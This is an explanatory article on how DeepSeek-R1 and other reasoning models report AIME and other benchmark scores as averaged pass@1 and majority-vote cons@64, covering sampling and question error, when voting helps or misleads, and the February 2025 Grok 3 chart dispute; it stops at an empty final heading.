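# How DeepSeek-R1 and other open-weight models report pass@1 and majority-vote scores

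## What did the DeepSeek-R1 paper report, and what do pass@1 and cons@64 measure?

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters, run it, and repeat DeepSeek's tests. It is also a reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports results on 20 benchmarks. Several of these results, labeled pass@1, are averages over repeated attempts at the same questions. For one mathematics exam, the paper also reports majority-vote scores, labeled cons@64, for some models. Readers can compare these numbers with those of other open-weight models only if they know how each developer produced them.

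Repeated attempts matter because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same question always gets the same answer. Sampling picks the next token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the model gives a token probability p, sampling at temperature T picks that token with probability proportional to p^(1/T). For example, if there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 75% and 25%, the likelier one is picked 75% of the time at temperature 1 and about 86% of the time at temperature 0.6. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

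One different token early in a chain of thought can lead to a different method and result. A model may therefore solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, so its score depends on how many attempts the tester runs and how they are combined.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for strong US high school students. It has two 15-question exam papers a year, so "AIME 2024" means 30 questions. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark answers without human judgement and count how many attempts reached the same one, which a majority vote requires.

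### OpenAI's precedent

OpenAI presented results this way before DeepSeek did. Its post *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024, gave three scores for the model on AIME 2024. With one sample per problem, o1 averaged 74% (11.1 out of 15 questions). With a consensus among 64 samples, it reached 83% (12.5). When OpenAI generated 1,000 samples per problem and re-ranked them with a learned scoring function, it reached 93% (13.9). The model's parameters were the same in all three cases, so the 19-point difference between the lowest and highest scores came from extra computation and the method of choosing among the answers.

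The post's appendix uses the labels "pass@1" and "cons@64", which DeepSeek also used four months later. OpenAI gave both scores for AIME and for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and only pass@1 for its other question-and-answer benchmarks. Voting raised o1's score from 74.4% to 83.3% on AIME but added only 0.7 points on GPQA Diamond, where it lowered the score on the biology questions from 69.2% to 68.4%. OpenAI did not publish the temperature with these figures, or the number of samples it averaged for pass@1. Outsiders could not have repeated the test anyway, because o1's parameters were not public.

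### DeepSeek's procedure

*DeepSeek-R1* reports more of the evaluation settings, including a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p value of 0.95. Before each draw, top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest, so that a very unlikely token cannot derail a long answer. Each response was capped at 32,768 tokens, including the chain of thought. A response that reaches the cap without a final answer presumably counts as wrong, because there is no answer to grade.

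For each question they then generated k responses, gave each a mark of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not, and took the mean:

pass@1 = (1/k) Σ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the mark for the i-th response. The formula gives pass@1 for one question, and the benchmark score is the mean over all questions. With 64 responses to each of 30 AIME questions, pass@1 is the share of the 1,920 responses that are correct.

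The majority-vote score, cons@64, also uses 64 responses per question. A program counts how often each final answer occurs and marks only the most common one. DeepSeek credits this method, also called self-consistency, to Wang and colleagues (2022). Each question earns 1 or 0, so on a 30-question exam cons@64 changes in steps of 3.3 points. Voting does not require the correct answer, so a user could apply the same method to an unsolved problem.

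DeepSeek sampled several answers per question, although a single greedy answer would take far less compute and give a repeatable score. According to DeepSeek, greedy decoding in reasoning models with long outputs led to more repetition and made scores vary significantly across checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at different points in its training. The paper has no measurements of either effect, so outsiders have to rely on the developers' account.

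Both are plausible, however. Once a text has begun to repeat itself, the most probable continuation is often another repetition, so greedy decoding can loop until it reaches the token limit. DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 in the model's README to prevent "endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". A little further training between checkpoints can change one early token and with it the rest of the chain of thought. The answer to a question can then flip from right to wrong even though the model's chance of solving it under sampling has barely changed. On AIME, each flip moves the greedy score by 3.3 points. An average over many samples follows the underlying chance more closely.

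R1's pass@1 is its average score at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, so a user who runs the model at temperature 1 or with greedy decoding may get a different result.

### Where the name pass@1 comes from

The pass@1 label has an older meaning in research on models that write computer programs. DeepSeek cites a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, in which pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Making only k attempts and checking for a success would give a very noisy estimate. The usual estimator therefore starts from a larger number of attempts, n, of which c are correct, and calculates the chance that k attempts picked at random from those n would include a correct one.

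Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Only n − c attempts are wrong, so C(n − c, k) of the possible choices contain no correct attempt. The estimate is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Take four attempts, one of them correct, and k = 2. There are six possible pairs, three of which miss the correct attempt, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. Now set k = 1. There are n ways to choose one attempt and n − c ways to choose a wrong one, which gives

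pass@1 = 1 − (n − c)/n = c/n

This is the plain average, and it equals DeepSeek's formula because the marks pᵢ add up to c. DeepSeek uses k for the number of samples, which Chen and colleagues call n.

DeepSeek wrote that it used "pass@k evaluation", with k as high as 64, and reported pass@1. Because of the change of letter, someone who knows the older notation could conclude that R1 got credit for a question if any one of 64 attempts succeeded. That would be pass@64, a much more generous score. In DeepSeek's procedure, every wrong attempt lowers the score, and generating more attempts does not raise the expected score. A less ambiguous name for the average is avg@64.

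Averaging pass@1 over 64 samples instead of 16 estimates the same quantity with less noise. Cons@16 and cons@64 are different quantities, because a larger vote can have a different winner, and pass@k can only rise as k grows. A developer that changes the number of samples without saying so therefore does little harm to an averaged pass@1, but changes what cons@k and pass@k mean.

### How many samples did DeepSeek take?

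The January 2025 paper gives k as typically between 4 and 64, "depending on the test set size", but the README gives 64 responses per query for all benchmarks that require sampling. In September 2025, *Nature* published a new version of the paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Its supplementary information lists k for individual benchmarks, and DeepSeek repeated those values in a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2026.

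| Document | Samples per question |
|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, January 2025 | Typically 4 to 64; 16 for the chart of AIME accuracy during training |
| README of DeepSeek | 64 wherever a benchmark requires sampling |
| *Nature* supplement, September 2025 | 64 for AIME and GPQA Diamond; 16 for MATH-500 and Codeforces; 8 for LiveCodeBench |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, revised January 2026 | Same values as the supplement |

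The paper and the README agree on 64 samples per question for AIME. For the other benchmarks, the README looks like a simplification, because MATH-500 (mathematics) and Codeforces and LiveCodeBench (programming) all received fewer samples. Taking fewer samples makes sense as a way to limit computation, since 500 MATH-500 questions with 16 samples each already require 8,000 responses, compared with 1,920 for 30 AIME questions with 64 samples each.

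DeepSeek used the "Pass@1" label inconsistently. The January 2025 table lists R1's score of 90.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, under "Pass@1", while the supplement lists the same score under "EM", for exact match. The label alone is therefore weak evidence that a score was averaged over many samples. The January paper and the README also give different AIME pass@1 scores for QwQ-32B-Preview, a competing open-weight model. The paper gives 50.0 and the README gives 44.0, although both give 60.0 as its majority-vote score.

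The model card that NVIDIA hosts for the next version, DeepSeek-R1-0528, lists the same temperature and top-p, but 16 responses per query and a limit of 64K tokens. The smaller sample only adds noise to the scores. The longer limit matters more because it leaves room for chains of thought that the old limit would have cut off, so it may account for part of any gain over the original R1.

### R1's own scores

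The headline result of the January 2025 paper was a pass@1 of 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2% for o1-1217, OpenAI's December 2024 version of o1. DeepSeek measured only R1's score. Its researchers had difficulty accessing the o1-1217 API from mainland China, so they took the 79.2% from OpenAI's official reports. Both figures appear in the same table, but only R1's has a published sampling procedure.

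*DeepSeek-R1* reports only pass@1 scores for R1 itself. Its cons@64 scores are for R1-Zero, a sister model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, and for the smaller "distilled" models that it trained on R1's outputs. People commonly think the paper also gave R1 a cons@64 score. In the methods passage, DeepSeek states generally that it also reports consensus results for AIME 2024, which a reader would naturally take to include R1. The January paper also put R1-Zero's majority-vote score at 86.7%, the same figure that DeepSeek later published for R1, which adds to the confusion.

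DeepSeek published R1's majority-vote score in September 2025, in the *Nature* supplement. The supplement and the revised *DeepSeek-R1* both give three AIME 2024 scores for R1: 79.8% for pass@1, 86.7% for the majority vote and 90.0% for pass@64. The average human competitor scored 37.8%. DeepSeek gave the two higher figures while discussing a weakness in R1's chains of thought, which sometimes follow a wrong line of reasoning to the end. An independent attempt may avoid the mistake.

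R1's majority-vote score of 86.7% is 26 questions out of 30, and its pass@64 of 90.0% is 27, so R1 failed three questions on all 64 attempts. If both scores come from the same batch of responses, there was exactly one question that R1 solved at least once but got wrong in the majority vote. Its pass@1 of 79.8% is equivalent to 23.94 questions, which is 20.2 percentage points short of a perfect average. The three questions it never solved account for 10 of those points, and questions it solved on only some attempts account for the other 10.2.

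### A worked example

DeepSeek did not include R1's success rate on each question with these scores. The rates in the following example are made up, chosen so that they reproduce the three published scores. Suppose that the 30 questions fall into four groups:

| Questions | Chance of a correct answer per attempt | Expected pass@1 credit | Questions won by vote | Expected number solved at least once in 64 |
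|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 20.00 | 20 | 20.00 |
| 6 | 65% | 3.90 | 6 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0% | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| **Total** | | **23.94** | **26** | **26.93** |

Dividing the totals by 30 gives 79.8%, 86.7% and 89.8%. The last figure is an expected value; in any one run the model solves a whole number of questions at least once, most likely 27, which is 90.0%.

The six questions in the second row account for nearly all of the gain from voting. The model answers each of them correctly on about 65% of attempts, and each failure lowers its pass@1 score. Among 64 attempts, about 42 will agree on the correct number. Even if all the wrong attempts gave the same answer, the correct one would lose the vote outright less than 1% of the time.

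Voting has the opposite effect on the question in the third row. Two or three of the 64 attempts will be correct, but the example assumes that some wrong number turns up more often, so the vote discards the correct answer. Pass@64 counts the question as solved if at least one attempt is correct, which has a probability of 1 − 0.96⁶⁴, or about 93%.

Pass@1 is the accuracy a user can expect from asking once. Cons@64 is the accuracy they can expect from asking 64 times and taking the most common answer, which takes about 64 times the computation. On a separate collection of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, according to the supplement, so 64 attempts at one problem would take more than 560,000 tokens. A user can achieve the pass@64 score only if they can recognise the correct answer among the candidates. Pass@64 is the ceiling for any method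 of choosing from the same 64 responses, including a learned scoring function like the one OpenAI used for its 93% score.

Quite different success rates would fit R1's scores equally well. With 26 questions at 92%, one at 2% and three at zero, the average is again 23.94, the majority vote is again correct on 26, and the most likely number solved at least once is again 27. The model would then be slightly unreliable on almost every question, whereas in the table it is perfectly reliable on 20 and unreliable on six. A user would notice the difference, but only R1's success rates on individual questions could show which case is closer.

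## How far does averaging over many samples make a score reliable?

An AIME score depends on luck in two ways. Sampling error arises because a model that solves a question on 65% of attempts may get it right or wrong on the attempts recorded. Question error arises because the exam could have used 30 other questions of the same kind, on which the model would have done better or worse. Taking 64 samples per question removes most of the sampling error but none of the question error.

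### The size of the two errors

Suppose an exam has Q questions, the tester takes k samples for each, and the model solves a given question with probability p. The standard error of the score is its typical distance from the value it estimates, and the variance is the square of that. A single attempt scores 1 or 0 and has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 1/2 and zero when p is 0 or 1. Averaging k independent attempts divides the variance by k, and averaging over the exam divides it again by Q.

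Question error comes from the spread of p. The more the success rates differ between questions, the more the score depends on which questions are in the exam. Adding the two parts gives a formula that Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, apply to programming tests:

variance of the score = Var(p)/Q + mean[p(1 − p)]/(Qk)

The number of samples, k, appears only in the second part. In the invented 30-question example that reproduces R1's scores, Var(p) is 0.114 and mean[p(1 − p)] is 0.047, which gives these standard errors in percentage points:

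| Samples per question | Sampling error | Question error | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

R1's real success rates may be different, but its published scores put an upper limit on the sampling error. R1 averaged 79.8% overall and never solved three of the questions. The sampling error is largest if R1 solved each of the other 27 at the same rate, about 89%. With 64 samples per question, that error is only 0.7 points.

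Question error doesn't affect the claim that R1 scores 79.8% on AIME 2024, because that claim is only about those 30 questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this case to a driving test with published questions. But most people read an AIME score as evidence of mathematical ability, and the full 6 points of question error apply to that reading.

Scores can differ widely between two years of the same exam, even with many samples per question. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, ran the 32-billion-parameter (32B) model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 with 64 samples per question. It averaged 71.8% on AIME 2024 and 56.6% on AIME 2025. Sampling error is about a point or less in each score. If the choice of questions adds an error of 6 points to each score, gaps of around 9 points between years are ordinary. The gap here is 15 points,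 so the 2025 exam may have been harder for models in general, or the model may have seen some of the 2024 questions in training.

The 6-point figure is approximate because the formula treats the questions as a random draw from a large pool. The exam's writers choose a mix of easy and hard questions, which probably makes the true error somewhat smaller.

A common mistake is to treat all 1,920 responses as independent tests of the model. In the example, that gives a standard error of 0.9 points, which is too small for claims about new questions (about a seventh of the question error) and too large for claims about the fixed set (nearly double the sampling error). Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of this mistake on 99 recent LeetCode problems, which they gave to 16 models five times under each of two prompts. Pooling the runs made the error bars about half the correct width for new problems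 and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

Their data also show that repeated runs add little precision to claims about new problems. Even unlimited runs would narrow the error bars by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, so there was little sampling error to remove. The limit in the AIME example is similar, at 16%. However, Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, and repetition may help more at the higher temperatures usual for reasoning models.

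### Comparing two models on the same exam

Averaging is much more useful for comparisons. When two models take the same exam, an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, so part of the question error cancels. If their success rates on a question are p₁ and p₂, the variance of the difference between their scores is

Var(p₁ − p₂)/Q + (mean[p₁(1 − p₁)] + mean[p₂(1 − p₂)])/(Qk)

If a second model matches the one in the example but solves the six uncertain questions on 75% of attempts instead of 65%, its expected score is 2 points higher. With one sample per question, the standard error of the difference is 5.4 points, and the better model will often score lower. With 64 samples, the standard error falls to 1.0 point, and the better model will nearly always score higher.

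Wang, a researcher at Meta, found the same pattern in real results. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. If a tester takes one answer per problem and ignores that both models answered the same problems, two models that each solve about half of them have to differ by 11 percentage points to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers the threshold to 8 points, and so does averaging over many answers per problem. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

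DeepSeek's January 2025 table gave only overall scores for R1 and o1-1217, so readers couldn't compare the two models question by question. The 0.6-point gap between the scores is about the size of R1's own sampling error, and o1-1217's sampling error is unknown, so the two models are tied on this evidence.

Models ranked next to each other are often statistically tied. Zhou and colleagues ranked their 16 models and compared each with the next one down on the same problems. For 12 of the 15 pairs, the difference was not significant at the 95% confidence level.

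### Measurements of sampling error

Zhu and colleagues published the score of every run for four of DeepSeek's distilled models. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters (1.5B), scored from 20.0% to 43.3% on AIME 2024 across 64 runs that differed only in the random choice of tokens. The standard deviation of those scores, their typical distance from the average, is 5.9 points. Dividing that by 8, the square root of 64, gives a standard error of about 0.7 points for the 64-run average.

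*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, reports very similar standard deviations of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.7 points for AIME 2024 scores averaged over 16, 32 and 64 samples, at the same temperature and token limit that DeepSeek used. They fall roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, as the formula predicts. They are larger than in the R1 example because a weaker model has more questions it solves only some of the time.

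In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) generated 512 answers to each AIME 2025 question with the same 1.5B distilled model. They then drew k of those answers at random for each question and calculated the score, repeating this 5,000 times. This procedure, called bootstrapping, estimates how much a score would vary between evaluations without rerunning the model. Averages over 16 samples varied by several points, and averages over 32 were still noisy. They recommend at least 64 samples with published error bars, and use 128 for their own main results. Their error bars cover only sampling error, so they suit comparisons between models on AIME 2025 but are too narrow for claims about mathematics in general.

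Averaging over many runs makes a score more reliable only if the runs are independent. Zhu and colleagues ran each question 16 times with the same seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, and repeated this for 16 different seeds. The 1.5B model's averages on AIME 2024 ranged from 18.3% to 36.7%. Running a model again with the same seed mostly reproduces the same answer, and for this model the results stopped changing after one or two runs in every case. Each 16-run average therefore contained only one or two independent samples. The formula predicts a wide range for so few samples, so this result is not evidence against averaging.

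With fresh random choices for each sample, their AIME 2024 averages came close to DeepSeek's:

| Distilled model | DeepSeek's score | Rerun, 64 samples | Second estimate (samples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28.9 | 31.2 | 29.1 (93) |
| 7B | 55.5 | 54.4 | 54.1 (116) |
| 14B | 69.7 | 69.2 | 69.2 (73) |
| 32B | 72.6 | 71.8 | 73.3 (76) |

The second estimate uses the number of samples that Zhu and colleagues calculated would give a margin of 1 point at 90% confidence. It nearly eliminates the largest gap from DeepSeek's figures, 2.3 points for the 1.5B model. Outsiders can therefore reproduce averaged scores to within a point or two, which they could not do with single runs.

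Their estimate of ordinary fluctuation is probably too low. They repeated whole 64-sample evaluations of 20 models, and for 18 of them the two AIME 2024 averages agreed to the first decimal place. Two independent averages for the 1.5B model should typically differ by about a point, so the software presumably reused the same random numbers. Some of the one- or two-point effects they report, such as the effect of moving the instruction before the question, may therefore be sampling error.

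### Claimed gains that shrink on retesting

After DeepSeek released its distilled models, other groups trained them further with reinforcement learning and reported higher scores. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested many of these models on the same software and hardware, running each one ten times on AIME. They concluded that, with the exception of DeepScaleR, most of the models built on DeepSeek's 1.5B model were not meaningfully better than the original.

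The table shows four of the retested models. The standard errors of the gains come from dividing the published standard deviations by the square root of ten.

| Model | AIME 2024 average | Gain over the original | AIME 2025 average | Gain over the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's original | 28.7 | | 22.3 | |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 0.2 ± 2.4 | 21.3 | −1.0 ± 2.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 6.0 ± 2.3 | 24.0 | 1.7 ± 2.6 |
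| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 7.6 ± 2.0 | 27.0 | 4.7 ± 2.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 8.3 ± 2.6 | 30.3 | 8.0 ± 2.1 |

The case against Open-RS1 is strong because its developers reported large gains and the retest found none. The broader conclusion goes too far. Hochlehnert and colleagues note that the improved scores lie within the range of the original model's individual runs. That is a good reason to distrust a paper that reports a single run, but an average of ten runs is about three times as precise. When ten-run averages are compared, FastCuRL's gain on AIME 2024 is as clear as DeepScaleR's. Its gain on AIME 2025 is smaller and less certain, which could mean that its training suited the 2024 questions better.

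They also describe the spread between runs as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. By the formula, the standard deviation from sampling cannot exceed 9.1 points for a single run on 30 questions, so the 15-point figure is more plausible as the gap between a model's best and worst runs.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks, far fewer than the 64 in *The Markovian Thinker*. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference being measured. For a model similar to the 1.5B one, ten runs leave a sampling error of about 1.9 points, which is small enough to detect an 8-point gain but not a 2-point gain.

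Some developers now publish the variation between runs with their scores. *Jais 3* (November 2026), a report on an Arabic-centric language model, gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs on each benchmark. Almost 90% of its results vary by less than a point. The least stable benchmark has only 100 questions, and its standard deviation averages 3.1 points. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, and these figures don't include the error from the choice of questions.

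### Errors that averaging preserves

If a test setting lowers the score on every run, it lowers the average by the same amount. Taking more samples makes the average more precise but doesn't correct this error.

When Zhu and colleagues reran four distilled models on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, their 64-sample averages were 2 to 7 points higher than DeepSeek's. They had always put the correct answer at option A, as some evaluation software does by default. When they put it in a random position, most models scored lower. Averages also moved by up to 3.9 points depending on whether the copy of AIME they used included a description of each question's diagram.

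The token limit can have a larger effect. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, measured 17.5% for the 1.5B model on AIME 2024 with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, while DeepSeek had reported 28.9% with a limit of 32,768. Other settings may account for part of that gap. Liu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using two versions of their own 7B model. Raising the limit from 32K to 64K tokens increased the AIME 2024 averages by 2.2 and 1.6 points. The longer limit for R1-0528 may have raised its score by a similar amount.

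Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions scored lower when the tester left out the chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message. They also ran identical tests on five computer clusters and saw AIME 2024 averages differ by up to 8 points. Hardware can change the rounding in a model's calculations, and even a tiny change can alter an early token. But each average covered only about ten runs, and sampling error alone would typically produce a gap of around 4 points between the highest and lowest of five such averages, so the effect of hardware is probably well below 8 points.

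Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, is harder to correct because outsiders usually cannot inspect that data. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of training methods, cites evidence that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory. A contaminated model may solve those questions on every attempt, so its average will look very stable.

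Reporting the score of the best checkpoint also inflates the result, because some checkpoints score well by luck. Robert and Qader give the example of a small model that scored 43.9% on AIME 2025 at its best checkpoint and 41.1% at the end of training. They ask for averages over several samples with confidence intervals, and for tests on exams published after a model's training data was collected.

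### The cost of 64 samples

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute for reasoning models. At R1's average length for competition problems, 64 samples for each of 30 questions use about 17 million reasoning tokens. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many samples.

Tests with more questions need fewer samples per question, because sampling error depends on the total number of responses, Qk. Four samples for each of 500 questions make 2,000 responses, about as many as 64 samples for each of 30 questions. Liu and colleagues accordingly took 64 samples on AIME and 4 on MATH-500. Under Zhu and colleagues' 1-point criterion, the distilled models needed 73 to 116 samples per question on AIME 2024 but 14 to 28 on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions.

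For claims about general ability, a tester with a fixed budget should usually add questions before adding samples. Running both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 with 32 samples per question takes as many responses as running one exam with 64. The sampling error stays about the same, while the question error in the example falls from 6.2 points to 4.4.

But new questions can be expensive. Zhou and colleagues calculate the most efficient number of samples from the cost of a new question relative to that of a response. With the success rates in the AIME example, 64 samples would be most efficient only if a new question cost about 10,000 times as much as a response. That ratio is conceivable for an original competition problem that no model has seen, but not for a question from a past exam that anyone can download.

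## What does the majority-vote score add, and when does it mislead?

In DeepSeek's tables, every model's majority-vote score on AIME 2024 is higher than its pass@1, in one case by almost 30 points. But when a model answers a question correctly only occasionally, voting can make it almost certain to get that question wrong.

### How a vote wins and loses

The correct answer wins a majority vote if it gets more votes than any other answer, even if it gets less than half of them. Suppose the answer to an AIME question is 113, and five attempts give 113, 113, 204, 87 and 650. 113 wins the vote, although three attempts were wrong. If the attempts give 113, 113, 204, 204 and 204 instead, 204 wins. Pass@1 is 40% in both cases, because two of the five attempts are correct.

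The table shows how often the majority vote is correct on two invented questions, each of which a model solves on 40% of attempts. On the first question, the other attempts are split evenly among six wrong answers, so adding attempts to the vote makes it more likely to be correct. On the second, half of all attempts give the same wrong answer and the remaining 10% are spread across other wrong answers, so adding attempts makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

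| Question | 1 sample | 64 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers scatter | 40% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Half of attempts share one wrong answer | 40% | About 20% | Under 0.1% |

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives a more extreme case, in which a correct answer that appears in only 20% of attempts can win if the wrong answers all differ. In the worst case, all the wrong attempts agree, and the correct answer needs more than half the votes.

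*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that as the number of samples grows, the majority-vote score approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. Cons@64 is therefore roughly a measure of that share. On any other question, the vote's accuracy falls to zero, even though the chance that at least one attempt is correct rises toward 100% if the model can solve the question at all.

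The most common answer is often wrong on difficult problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models from two families on hard science problems, and on most of the problems a 64-sample vote was less accurate than a single sample. The overall score can still rise because the losses are small. A question the model solves on 10% of attempts can lose only 10 points, while one it solves on 60% can gain 40. The study also looked for a way to predict, with little compute, which problems voting would hurt, but neither agreement among the first few samples nor the model's uncertainty about individual tokens worked.

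*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) sorted questions into five groups by single-sample accuracy. Voting improved accuracy on the easy questions and either made no difference or lowered it on the hard ones. Some of that pattern is arithmetic, because when a model rarely solves a question, its most common answer is usually wrong. The more useful finding for someone relying on a vote is that strong agreement among samples made a correct answer more likely, but far from guaranteed.

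### Which tests allow a vote

AIME's whole-number answers are easy to match for a majority vote, but on other mathematics tests the tester must first make sure that equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, count as one. Two good essays will almost never match, and nor will two correct programs unless they are very short. A tester could run the programs on the same inputs and group them by output, but that requires suitable inputs and an extra stage of testing.

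Multiple-choice answers are easy to count, but wrong attempts can't spread across many different answers. With four options, there are only three wrong answers, so the correct one needs at least a quarter of the samples to win the vote. This may be one reason voting added so little to o1's GPQA Diamond score in OpenAI's post.

### Rankings that change with the score

DeepSeek's January 2025 tables in *DeepSeek-R1* contain both AIME 2024 scores for 13 models. These nine show how differently voting can affect them (o1-0912 is OpenAI's September 2024 version of o1):

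| Model | Pass@1 | Cons@64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-0912 | 74.4 | 83.3 | 8.9 |
| R1-Zero | 71.0 | 86.7 | 15.7 |
| Distilled Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 80.0 | 10.3 |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 27.8 |
| Distilled Llama-8B | 50.4 | 80.0 | 29.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 60.0 | 10.0 |
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 23.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 26.7 | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 4.1 |

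R1-Zero scores lower than o1-0912 on pass@1 but higher on cons@64, the majority-vote score. The distilled 7B model scores 14.2 points lower than the 14B on pass@1 but 3.3 points higher on cons@64. A developer could truthfully rank either model in each pair first by choosing which score to report.

However, both voted leads are only one question wide. With voting, R1-Zero answered 26 questions correctly to o1-0912's 25, and the 7B answered 25 to the 14B's 24. If the top two answers to one question have nearly the same number of votes, a new set of 64 samples could erase the lead. The 14B's advantage on pass@1 is many times the sampling error, so it is clearly the more accurate model for a single attempt on this exam. The voted scores do show that voting closes most or all of the gap, but it takes far more computation. A 7B model needs roughly half the computation per token of a 14B model,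 so 64 attempts by the 7B take about 32 times as much computation as one attempt by the 14B, if the responses are equally long.

The R1-Zero reversal disappears in the revised version of the paper. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* reports a pass@1 of 77.9% for R1-Zero and the same majority-vote score as before, 86.7%. R1-Zero therefore beats o1-0912 on both measures, and its gain from voting shrinks from 15.7 points to 8.8.

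A stronger example is the distilled Llama-8B against QwQ-32B-Preview. Their pass@1 scores are practically identical, but the 8B wins six more questions by vote. An average of 50% can mean that a model always solves 15 questions and never solves the other 15, in which case voting adds nothing. It can also mean that the model solves all 30 half the time, and then voting solves nearly all of them if the errors scatter. The 8B is closer to the second case. (With the lower pass@1 of 44.0% in DeepSeek's README, QwQ-32B-Preview gains 16 points, still far fewer than the 8B.)

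The two scores together also put an upper limit on the 8B model's reliability on the questions it got right by majority vote. Its pass@1 of 50.4% means it answered an average of 15.1 of the 30 questions correctly per attempt. It got 24 right by majority vote, so its average success rate on those 24 was at most 63%. Someone who saw only the 80.0% majority-vote score would not expect the model to fail about half the time when asked once.

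The table lists a score of 52.7% on 30 questions, which is 15.8 correct answers. A single vote per question can't produce a fraction. The score would fit an average over five separate votes, or it may be a mistake.

### The Grok 3 dispute

Mixing the two scores in one chart caused a public argument in February 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI had just announced Grok 3, whose parameters were not public. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), dated 19 February, reported 93.3% for Grok 3's reasoning mode on AIME 2025, an exam released only a week before. xAI disclosed the majority vote in the post, which attributed the score to "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)".

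The problem was the comparison of Grok 3 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which is the small reasoning model o3-mini at its highest effort setting. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the AIME 2025 figures. The o3-mini-high score came from MathArena, a site that tests models on recent competitions.

| Model | Pass@1 | Cons@64 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 86.6 | Not in xAI's chart |
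| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |

Ranking the models by pass@1 reverses the order given by xAI's highest scores. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) reproduces the exchange that followed. Boris Power of OpenAI accused the Grok team of having incentives to "cheat and deceive in evals" and wrote that o3-mini was better on every evaluation. An OpenAI employee also objected that the chart left out o3-mini-high's cons@64 score. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used".

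Babuschkin was right that OpenAI had also published charts that mixed the two kinds of score. But according to Data Phoenix, OpenAI's chart compared its new model, o3-mini-high, on a single attempt with the older o1 at medium effort with 64 votes, and o3-mini-high still won. That result is more convincing because only the older model had the benefit of voting. In xAI's chart, the new model had that benefit, so its lead could have come from voting alone.

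Power was therefore right about the headline comparison on AIME 2025, but the claim about "every eval" goes well beyond what those figures can support. The figures also don't show that Grok 3 would have lost a fair comparison of voted scores, because o3-mini-high's voted score was missing. Grok 3's 93.3% is 28 questions out of 30, so o3-mini-high would have needed at least 29 to beat it.

The label could also get lost when other people repeated the results. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a news summary, described the reasoning models' setting as a "large but unspecified amount of computation". A reader of that description would not know that a vote might be involved.

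### Which score should come first?

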